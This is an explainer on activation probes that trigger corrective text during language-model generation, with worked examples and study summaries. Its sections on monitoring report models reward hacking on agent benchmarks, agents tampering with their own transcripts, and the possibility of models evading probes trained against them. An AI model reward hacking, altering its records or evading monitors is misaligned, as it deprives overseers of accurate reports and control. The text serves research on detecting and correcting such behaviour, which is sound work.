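# Activation-Triggered Text Interjections for Correcting Language Models at Runtime

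## What is an activation-triggered text interjection?

An activation-triggered text interjection is text that a system inserts into a language model's output while the model is still writing, after a classifier detects signs of a problem in the model's internal computations. The text may be a warning, a request to recheck or a correction. The model then continues writing with the inserted text as part of its context. Researchers have tried the method on false statements in long factual answers and on mistakes in step-by-step mathematics.

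"Interjection" is a descriptive label, and the studies use other names. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls the inserted sentence an "inline intervention". *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested a version called "reprompt", and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used the term "selective re-prompting". "Thinking Intervention", from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), is a broader term that covers any text a system inserts into a model's reasoning, regardless of what prompts the insertion.

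### Tokens and activations

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In symbols, y_j = LM([x, y_<j]), which means that the j-th token of the answer depends on the prompt x and on every earlier token of the answer.

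Inserted text affects the output because a language model generates each token based on the text before it. If the system adds "let me check that date" to the end of a half-written answer, every later token depends on those words just as it depends on the words the model produced. An early mistake can affect everything after it in the same way.

Models do not always treat inserted text as their own. Early in their project, when Prasad and colleagues were still writing the insertions by hand, they saw the model comment on the inserted text and address whoever had inserted it as "you."

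A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Goel and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a single token yields about 131,000 numbers. Probes usually read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

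A probe is a small classifier that uses only a model's activations to estimate a property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a claim is false. The model computes these activations before it produces the next token, so a probe can in principle flag an error before the faulty words appear, unlike a filter that reads only the finished text.

### The loop

The basic procedure has five steps, which repeat for as long as the model writes:

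1. Software copies the activation at one or more chosen layers.
2. The probe turns that activation into a score.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold, a fixed value that the designers set beforehand.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the system inserts text into the context.
5. The model resumes writing from the end of the inserted text.

Live systems can read activations in this way. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that copies activations at the layers and token positions an operator has listed, passes them to a probe, and can end the response. In vLLM, an engine that serves many users' requests in one batch, the stop takes effect one step late, so the model generates at least one extra token after the one that triggered it. Undercurrent shares only the trigger with the full mechanism, because it stops the response instead of inserting text. A system that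 inserted text would have the same delay, and would have to delete the extra tokens or continue from them.

Prasad and colleagues built the whole loop around Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT, with the steps in a slightly different order. The model first drafts an answer. One probe marks the spans that contain checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. The system finds the earliest span that scores above 0.7, inserts an interjection directly after it, sometimes mid-sentence, and has the model continue writing from there. The probes skip the inserted text and resume scanning after it. The loop ends when no remaining claim passes the threshold, when the system has made 30 interjections, or when the answer reaches its length limit.

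### A worked example

The simplest probe is linear. In the form that Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use, the score is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so the score can be read as a probability of error. The values of w and b are learned from labelled cases. For these, Yuan and colleagues used a model's solutions to 100 mathematics problems, each labelled by whether its final answer was wrong.

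One answer in *Features as Rewards* contained the claim that the European Commission blocked Siemens' purchase of Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block the merger, but in 2019. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation at the end of this claim has only three entries, h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and training has produced w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −0.9. Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.3, adding b gives 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. If the threshold is 0.7, the trigger fires.

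The system then inserted a sentence that opened with "actually, let me check that", disclaimed any knowledge of such a blocked acquisition in 2005, and advised the reader to double-check the source. The model went on with its answer, now with both the false date and the retraction in its context. (The real probe was more elaborate than the formula above. It combined activations from two layers across the whole span.)

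The interjection withdrew the wrong date without supplying the right one. The probe could not have helped, because it outputs a single number that carries no information about the correct answer. Models can also fail to correct errors that a probe has detected. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise solutions after a probe had flagged likely errors, accuracy did not improve.

### Thresholds, precision, recall and AUROC

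A lower threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more correct text. Goel and colleagues compared three thresholds. Their default maximises the difference between the share of faulty cases that fire the trigger and the share of correct cases that do. The conservative threshold is the 99th percentile of scores on correct text, so about one correct case in a hundred causes a false alarm. The loose threshold is 0.7 times the default.

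Suppose an answer makes 100 factual claims, 20 of them false, and a probe flags 13 claims, 11 of which are false. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 11 out of 13, or 0.85. Recall is the share of false claims that are flagged, which is 11 out of 20, or 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so it does not depend on the threshold for flagging. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs in this example, and if the false claim scores higher in 1,504 of them, the AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

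These invented figures are close to real ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the trigger in *Features as Rewards* had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, although the probe that scores claims had reached an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. A system can therefore miss nearly half of the false claims even when its probe ranks claims very well. This happens because a high threshold raises precision but lowers recall, and because on running text the other probe must correctly mark where a claim starts and ends before the first probe can score it.

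### Design choices

Studies differ in what fires the trigger and when the system checks. Prasad and colleagues score every claim, and Goel and colleagues score every step of a calculation. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) check once, just before the model gives its final answer to a mathematics problem.

Other methods insert text without reading activations. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, a monitor compares the latest tokens with a list of strings, such as "wait" or the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and adds text when they match. Inserting text at the start of the reasoning worked best, and most of the experiments do this. "Budget forcing", one of the comparison methods in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), adds "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning. Such results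 are evidence about how inserted text affects a model, but they cannot show whether a probe picks the right moment to insert it. The moment matters, since Sun and colleagues found that rechecking phrases which lowered accuracy when inserted into every solution did far less damage when a probe chose the solutions.

The interjected text can contain very little information or a great deal. A bare "Wait" doesn't identify an error, but in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) it made models reflect openly on mistakes more often. An instruction to recheck, such as "Wait, let me double check" in Sun and colleagues' experiments, specifies an action, but the model still has to find the error. A specific correction states what is wrong and supplies a replacement, so it can also introduce a new error. A retrieved fact would add information from outside the model. *Detection Without Correction*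 (2026) suggests, but does not test, using a probe to trigger a document search before the model begins its answer.

The interjected text can be a fixed phrase, which takes no effort to write but cannot refer to the particular mistake. Human experts can also draft the text in advance, or a second model can write it to fit the task. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to help decide when a model should ask a question and a separate teacher model to supply the answer.

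Prasad and colleagues have the model write its own interjection in a separate context. The prompt presents the draft as a student's work in which a grader has flagged a claim, and the model must maintain, retract or correct that claim. Only retractions and corrections go into the answer, so the model can in principle reject a false alarm by maintaining the claim.

Interjections also differ in what happens to the faulty passage. Appending an interjection leaves the error in place, so the reader sees both the claim and its withdrawal, and later tokens still depend on both. Replacing the passage removes the error from the context, but the system has to know which passage to remove. In the "replace-prior" variant that Goel and colleagues tested, the system regenerates the step just before the one where the probe fired. Their probe detects that something earlier is corrupt but not where, so the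 choice of step is a guess. *Features as Rewards* at one point describes its interventions as replacing the original span, but its detailed procedure and printed examples show the text appended.

An interjection is inline if it stays in the running context, so that everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Prasad and colleagues also ran a non-inline version, which records each correction for later viewing and leaves the answer unchanged. In their experiment, most of the drop in false statements came from the effect of inline text on what the model wrote next.

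Designers also cap the number of interjections, partly to limit computation. Goel and colleagues allow three per problem, Prasad and colleagues allow thirty per long answer, and the budget-forcing runs in *Inherited, Not Invented* allow between one and six. A cap also limits the damage when interjections trigger one another in a loop. In an early version of Prasad and colleagues' system, the probe occasionally fired again right after an interjection, which triggered another, until the answer became incoherent. Adding line breaks after each inserted sentence fixed this.

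### Steering vectors, refusal and standing instructions

Three other ways of controlling a model are easy to confuse with interjections. A steering vector is a direction that the system adds to a model's activations at runtime to change the model's behaviour. It adds no text, so the transcript contains no record of the change.

Refusal means declining a request or ending the response instead of correcting it. It can use the same trigger as an interjection, as when the probe in Undercurrent cuts off an answer, but the user doesn't get the rest of the answer.

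A standing instruction, such as a line in the prompt to avoid commas, is in the context from the start. It has no trigger, so it is there whether or not the model is about to go wrong. A reminder that a chatbot or coding agent receives partway through a session is an interjection by this definition, but it is activation-triggered only if a probe sets it off.

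## How well can a probe tell when to interrupt?

An interjection can help only if the trigger fires on real problems, and early enough for the model to act on the inserted text. Researchers have tested whether probes can detect reward hacking, malicious requests, harmful answers and mathematical errors. Almost all of these studies measured whether the probe's alarms were correct, but did not insert text when an alarm went off.

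### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, ran three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and found hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts.

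The researchers used simple synthetic coding examples to look for a direction in the activations that accompanies hacking. Their method, difference in means, takes the average activation on examples with hacking and subtracts the average on examples without it. As an invented example, suppose activations have two numbers each, and average (0.9, 0.2) with hacking and (0.1, 0.4) without it. The direction is then (0.8, −0.2). With these numbers as the weights of a linear probe, an activation of (1.0, 0.5) scores 0.7 and an activation of (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.06.

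Such a direction might reflect an incidental feature of the examples, such as a coding style. To check, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about computers built to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another was about a system that turned aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information in its images. Neither passage is a coding exercise, which suggests that the direction represents something closer to cheating in general.

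Goodfire reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and flag hacks that a second language model misses when it reads the first model's reasoning. The second model may miss them because models have some control over what they write. Goodfire points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

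These results support using the probe to detect hacking, but they don't show that acting on its signal corrects the model. Goodfire suggests that developers could pause a run when the probe fires, or find and repair the tasks that invite cheating, but at publication it was still researching how much such measures would help. Goodfire also defines hacking broadly, counting models that recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests. Some of those models might have solved the task properly without interruption.

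### Rare problems and false alarms

When half of all attempts involve hacking, even a mediocre probe's alarms will mostly be correct. Most problems developers want to catch are much rarer, so false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is bad, that the probe catches 90% of bad responses, and that it also fires on 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are bad and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good responses, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

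precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)),

where b is the share of responses that are bad (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. With b at 0.5 and the same probe, precision rises to 99%.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 claims were false, 85% of the probe's flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged 2 of the 80 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If only 1 claim in 1,000 were false, about 2% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

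An interjection system also checks many times per response. If each of 50 sentences has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good response has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of receiving at least one needless interjection. Across 100,000 responses, or 5 million sentences, that produces about 50,000 false alarms. If each of the 100 bad responses contains a single bad sentence, and the probe catches 90 of these, fewer than 1 alarm in 500 is correct.

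The designers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per sentence, or 1 in 5,000, to bring the risk back down to 1% per response. A threshold that strict would also miss more real errors. The independence assumption probably exaggerates the number of responses affected. Neighbouring sentences tend to get similar scores, so false alarms would cluster in a few responses, though their total number would not fall.

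A needless recheck is less of a problem for the user than a needless refusal, but phrases that prompt the model to recheck its answer can also lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Long contexts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how well probes work when they have far more text to check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes in the paper read only the input, and the researchers did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

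Most of the probes learned from short prompts. For the long-context tests, the researchers buried a request in software code, and the harmless versions of these prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on how a probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
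|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

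Averaging token scores fails in long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few malicious ones. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a malicious request scores 5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a 60-token prompt, the average is (250 − 10) / 60 = 4. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is almost exactly the −1 it would be without the request.

Taking the maximum solves that problem but causes more false alarms, because a single high score anywhere in the prompt is now enough to trigger one, and a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce such a score. The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts rose from 1.9% to 44.0%, roughly as expected from the arithmetic for repeated checks.

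Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for their further experiments. The probe takes a weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe and keeps distant text from diluting the signal. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

On short prompts, the chosen probe catches 91% of attacks and fires on 0.7% of ordinary requests, which is close to the figures in the invented example. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of its alarms would be right. It does worse on harder material, missing 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model has disguised as stories. It also fires on 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Better pooling alone may not make a trigger reliable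 in long chatbot or agent sessions, which have many turns as well as many tokens.

### Before, during or after the error

A probe can fire before an error appears in the text, while the model is making it, or after the model has settled on a wrong answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this timing by scoring, with probes, every token of the reasoning that seven open models wrote before answering. They call the series of scores a probe trajectory. One set of probes predicted whether the final response would be harmful, and another predicted whether the answer to a math problem would be wrong.

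Scores from single tokens were too noisy to use, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmful responses, probes that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for probes that took the maximum over the whole sequence. To track the reasoning as it was written, the researchers used a running maximum over all the text so far. An interjection system with this design would probably have to reset the maximum after each insertion, because otherwise peaks from before the correction would still affect the score.

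Probe predictions for mathematics were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while those for harmful responses improved gradually as the model wrote more.

The early signal in mathematics is of limited use. Its peak AUROC was low before features describing the shape of the trajectory were added, ranging from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH (competition problems) and from 0.31, which is worse than guessing, to 0.76 on GSM8K (school word problems). The extra features helped within each dataset but often failed to transfer to the other. After 5% of the reasoning, the model may not have made a mistake yet. The probe might be detecting that the problem is hard, which would justify a general warning but give the model nothing specific to correct. A probe can also recognise that a context is corrupt without being able to predict whether the model will fail.

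The case for early detection is clearer for agents, since their actions can do damage. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, probes can detect signals of risk inside a model before it takes any overt action. The post also cautions that these probes may partly recover evidence already in the text, such as a mention of passwords or account permissions.

At the other extreme, a probe may fire when the answer is already fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which this happens. They cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and recorded its confidence in that answer. If p_i is the confidence after sentence i, the sentence's contribution is

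Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1),

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning, then 0.15, 0.85 and 0.90 after the first three sentences. The second sentence is the boundary, because it added 0.70.

The jump is usually abrupt. On mathematics problems, the largest jump for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The timing depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The models then kept writing, often with what looked like doubts about the answer or rechecks of it, but this text had little effect on the result.

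To test this, the researchers corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

An interjection may therefore have much less effect after the boundary than before it. But Scalena and colleagues did not test interjections, and a specific correction from outside might change an answer that the model's own rechecking does not. They also kept only problems on which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Rechecking a correct answer should leave it unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can still be persuaded to change wrong ones.

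The researchers also trained a probe to recognise the boundary, so that a system could end the reasoning there and save computation. On problems like those in its training data, the probe fired within two sentences after the boundary in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's solutions and fired too early in 6%. For Gemma-4-26B, it fired within two sentences after the boundary in 62% of solutions, fired too early in 16% and missed the boundary in 25%. Where it did not fire early, the median delay was 9% of the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b and 30% for Gemma-4-26B. On unfamiliar kinds of problems, early firing reached 21% for a third model, Qwen3-14B.

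This experiment comes close to the full loop because the probe's alarm led the system to add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase that elicits the answer. However, this text stopped the model's reasoning instead of correcting it. When the system acted after one alarm, gpt-oss-20b retained 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of its reasoning tokens. Waiting for five consecutive alarms raised retained accuracy to 98% but reduced the token savings to 26%. The same rule would reduce false alarms in an interjection system, but each extra sentence of waiting brings the model closer to commitment or takes it further past that point.

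Studies differ on what determines how early models commit to an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found that task difficulty affects how long models keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than task difficulty. If they are right, designers would have to measure the useful window for interjections separately for each model.

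### Reading activations or reading text

A system could decide when to interrupt without a probe, by using the model's confidence in its own output or by having a second model read the text.

The model already computes a probability for every token, so output confidence seems to require the least extra computation, but these probabilities measure confidence in the next word rather than in the final answer. To measure confidence in the final answer, Scalena and colleagues had to interrupt the reasoning and elicit an answer after every sentence, which takes up to n + 1 runs of the model for n sentences. Their probe estimated the same confidence from activations in a single run. High confidence is also a poor sign that an answer is final. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave an average probability of 0.69 to intermediate answers that it later abandoned.

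A second model that reads the text is more flexible than a probe, since its operators can describe a new problem in a prompt instead of collecting labelled examples. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and that the weaker model GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. In *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best such monitors detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96, and making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect on the results.

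The main drawback of having a second model read the text is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that a reader as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running the system, while their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a Gemini reader. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using around a million times less computation. Probes need so little because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Meyoyan and Del Corro point out in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* that a separate model also takes up memory and adds delay. The delay matters more than usual for interjections, because the system must either hold back the answer while the second model reads it or let the first model continue and then delete what it wrote in the meantime.

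Comparisons between probes and language models that read the written reasoning give mixed results. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues asked three language models to predict harmful responses from the reasoning, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Their maximum-score probes, trained with a simple template, reached 0.82 to 0.97 on the same task. In 3 to 12% of cases, the reasoning did not match the harmfulness of the final response, which limits how accurate any prediction based on the reasoning alone can be. But the probes had the advantage of training data from the same source as the test, and on a different dataset they scored between 0.31 and 0.88. They also caught only about 40% of the cases in which the reasoning and the response did not match, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

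Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their chosen probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks and more accurate on long ones, but it missed 42% of disguised attacks, while Flash missed 21%.

Some of the advantage of probes may come from training rather than from access to activations. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* introduces nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 reader does poorly with unfamiliar data. Probes often did better than the reader, but so did a simple classifier that counts words. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studies a very small model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the grading program. Probes detected the resulting cheating almost perfectly, but so did basic text checks such as string matching. The model had learned only obvious tricks, so this result does not contradict Goodfire's finding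 that probes can catch subtler ones.

Developers can also combine the two methods in a cascade, where a probe checks everything and passes only uncertain cases to a more expensive language model. With the chosen Gemini probe, sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash for everything, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, notes that Anthropic uses a similar cascade but classifies whole exchanges, including the model's output, which is closer to what an interjection system needs.

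A cascade can also have the reader check every alarm, which helps most when problems are rare. In the example with 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, suppose the reader also recognises 90% of real problems and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. It would confirm 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, raising precision from 8% to 89% while reading only about 1% of responses. This assumes the probe and the reader make unrelated mistakes. If the same harmless text misleads both, the improvement will be smaller.

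Steering can fail to fix an error even when the probe detects it correctly, and models trained against a probe may learn to evade it. A more immediate limit is that only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that uses a closed model through its provider's interface has to rely on the text.

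## Do interjections reduce false statements in long answers?

Interjections and training together reduced false statements in long answers by 58% in the closest test of the full mechanism so far. Prasad and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-3-12B-IT with the two-probe system described earlier. Repairs to flagged claims accounted for less than a quarter of the reduction, and most of the rest came from the model making fewer errors in later text.

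### The questions and the grader

The questions came from LongFact++, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. Prasad and colleagues trained on about 20,000 of them and kept 999 for the final test, split almost evenly among biography, medicine, law and academic citations. They asked the model for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so it could not avoid errors by being vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. Without any intervention, Gemma averaged about 64 claims per answer, of which 17.5 were false.

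Gemini also labelled the examples that trained the probes. If it made systematic mistakes, the system may have learned to match them, and the test would not reveal this. The researchers checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, which reduces but does not remove the risk.

### Training the model to write interjections

The original model was bad at fixing its own errors. When Prasad and colleagues gave it 1.14 million false claims from its own answers, it tried to correct 48% of them, defended 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.

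The researchers improved the model's interjections with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They estimated that having Gemini check every output against the web would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Instead, they trained two more probes to predict the results of Gemini's checks, one for corrections and one for retractions, and spent about $3,800 on scoring. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score just by changing its activations.

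For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 interjections, and training compared each one's score with the group's average. If three interjections scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5, so training would make the first more likely and the last less likely. The original model also judged the interjections, and those that were unreadable or too vague received no reward or a small penalty.

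A good retraction is easier to write than a good correction because it doesn't require the right answer. To keep the model from retracting everything, the researchers limited the reward for a retraction to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a correction. They also subtracted a penalty λ from the score of each retraction and updated it at every step:

λ_new = λ_old + 0.2 × (r − 0.4),

where r is the share of interjections that were retractions. If r was 0.6, the penalty rose by 0.04. If r dropped below 0.4, the penalty fell.

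After 360 training steps, the model fixed or properly retracted 52% of the false claims that the probe caught, up from 17% before training. When answering a question, the full system also writes 32 candidate interjections for each flagged claim. It takes the most common choice among maintaining, retracting and correcting, then uses the candidate with the highest probe score. For the trained model, this step made little difference, raising the overall reduction in false statements from about 57% to 58%.

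Choosing among candidates helped the original model more. With 256 candidates per claim, it fixed or retracted 34% of caught errors when the probes chose, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own candidates from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations contained information about interjection quality that its written ratings did not reflect.

### Where the 58% comes from

The results below are averages over three runs. "False claims written" counts errors before any credit for repairing them.

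| System | Claims per answer | False claims written per answer | Caught errors fixed or retracted | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no inline interjections | 63.6 | 17.5 | not applied | baseline |
| Original model, inline interjections | 61.3 | 13.0 | 21% | 31% |
| Trained model, interjections recorded but not inserted | 63.4 | 15.8 | 52% | 31% |
| Trained model, inline, one candidate | 59.4 | 9.7 | 56% | 57% |
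| Trained model, inline, best of 32 candidates | 59.1 | 9.6 | 58% | 58% |

The overall reduction is

1 − (G + W − R) / G₀,

where G₀ is the number of false claims in an original answer, G is the number in the new answer, R is the number that interjections fixed or retracted, and W is the number of true claims that they wrongly withdrew or changed. For the full system, this gives 1 − (9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1) / 17.5, or 58%.

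Prasad and colleagues divided the total reduction into three parts. Training alone lowered the number of false claims from 17.5 to 15.8, or 10 percentage points of the reduction. Having interjections in the context lowered it to 9.6, another 35 points. Repairs removed 3.1 more, but the system also damaged 0.9 true claims, so the net gain was 2.2, or 13 points.

The original model with inline interjections and the trained model without them each reduced false statements by 31%. For the original model, about 26 points of that came from writing fewer errors and 5 from repairs. For the trained model, 10 points came from writing fewer errors and 21 from repairs that the system recorded separately, so a user who saw only its answer, without those repairs, would get just the 10-point reduction.

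Retracted claims also count as removed errors, even though they stay in the answer. A reader who skims could see the false claim and miss the retraction, so the practical benefit may be smaller than 58%.

Inline text also had a large effect without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma directly on their correction and retraction data. Without interjections, this version wrote as many false claims as the original model, but inline interjections reduced them by 39% overall, including 33 points from having the interjections in the context. The researchers evaluated this version in only one run.

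### What happened to individual errors

The trigger caught 56% of the false claims. Of these, the full system fixed 22%, retracted 36%, and tried but failed to repair 42%. For every 100 false claims the model wrote, the system fixed about 12, retracted 20, failed to repair 24, and missed 44.

Many successful fixes replaced an invented detail with a more general statement. One answer cited a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The interjection said that no such book was known and that Valiant had published his main contributions in research papers. The correction is accurate, but it doesn't name the paper the reader probably needs.

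Failed repairs often withdrew true information. In an answer about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case, the model invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner. The interjection rejected the businessman but also cast doubt on whether the case existed. Another answer listed the wrong conference for a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a real machine-learning algorithm, and the interjection described the algorithm as unfamiliar. The formula counts these as failed repairs and deducts nothing more for the new misinformation.

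The option to maintain a claim was meant to protect true statements from false alarms. The original model, writing a single interjection, maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. The trained model maintained almost none of them, probably because training rewarded only corrections and retractions. As a result, the full system withdrew or changed nearly one true claim per answer. Even before training, the option may have offered little protection, since the original model maintained false claims about as often.

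### Why later text contained fewer errors

Prasad and colleagues suggest that seeing interjections in its context makes the model more cautious. In a blog post about the work, they also suggest that withdrawing an early error may keep the model from building later claims on it. Both could be true. If caution explains most of the effect, interjections should reduce errors even on unrelated points, whereas the second explanation predicts a benefit only for claims that depend on the withdrawn one.

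The model made fewer false statements with interjections, and not just because it made fewer claims. The full system made 59.1 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model and 63.4 for the trained model without interjections. Interjections therefore lowered the total by about 4 claims per answer, but they lowered the number of false claims by about 6. The number of claims that Gemini did not judge false rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.5. Some of these may come from the interjections themselves, which often contain factual statements, and others were claims that Gemini could not verify.

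The original model's results fit the caution explanation better. Its interjections properly fixed or retracted only 21% of caught errors, yet it wrote 26% fewer false claims with the interjections in its context. If interjections helped only by withdrawing errors that later claims would have built on, such poor repairs should have helped less. This evidence is not decisive, because even a failed correction can make the model less likely to rely on a claim by casting doubt on it.

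The researchers also looked for signs of the effect inside the model. They ran answers through the original model and grouped tokens with similar activations. In an answer from the trained model, the text of separate interjections formed one large cluster. Prasad and colleagues take this as a hint that one interjection primes the model to be precise in the text that follows. They did not find the same pattern in answers from the original model. Interjections reduced that model's errors too, so the clustering can't be necessary for the effect. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and it did not test whether the clustering causes any of the improvement.

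Interjections can also make the model too cautious. One question was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The system first corrected a mistaken detail about a raid. It later inserted text denying any knowledge of the case, and for the rest of the answer the model alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers failed this way, typically after an incorrect interjection near the start contradicted the premise of the question. These failures show that inserted text can change how the model treats a whole topic, for better or worse. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more capable model, trained with interjections in its context, would avoid the problem.

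The experiment has no control that isolates the effect of the probe's timing. Every interjection followed a claim that the probe had flagged, and the researchers did not try inserting the same kind of text at random places or compare the system with a standing instruction to be careful about facts. If randomly placed interjections reduced later errors just as much, the 35 points would come from repeated reminders that the answer may be wrong, and a method without a probe might achieve much of the same effect. If they worked less well, that would be evidence that the probe is needed for more than repairing individual claims.

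About three-quarters of the original model's claims were not false, so most random interjections would cast doubt on statements that needed no correction. That is a good reason to use a probe in practice, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed to the gain in this experiment.

### Retrieving facts when the model is uncertain

When a model writes its own interjection, it can draw only on information it already has. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this limit by searching an outside source and inserting the passages it finds. Many systems search once, before the model begins its answer, but some wait for signs that the model needs more information.

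The simplest signs come from the model's output. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in the draft has a low probability. *SeaKR* (2024) instead estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states before each reasoning step. It searches when uncertainty is high and uses the same estimate to choose among the passages it finds. *Probing-RAG* (2024) applies a probe to Gemma-2B's activations after the model has written its reasoning and an answer, and uses the result to determine whether to search again. SeaKR and Probing-RAG both use internal signals to control what text enters the context, but neither identifies a particular false statement while the model is writing.

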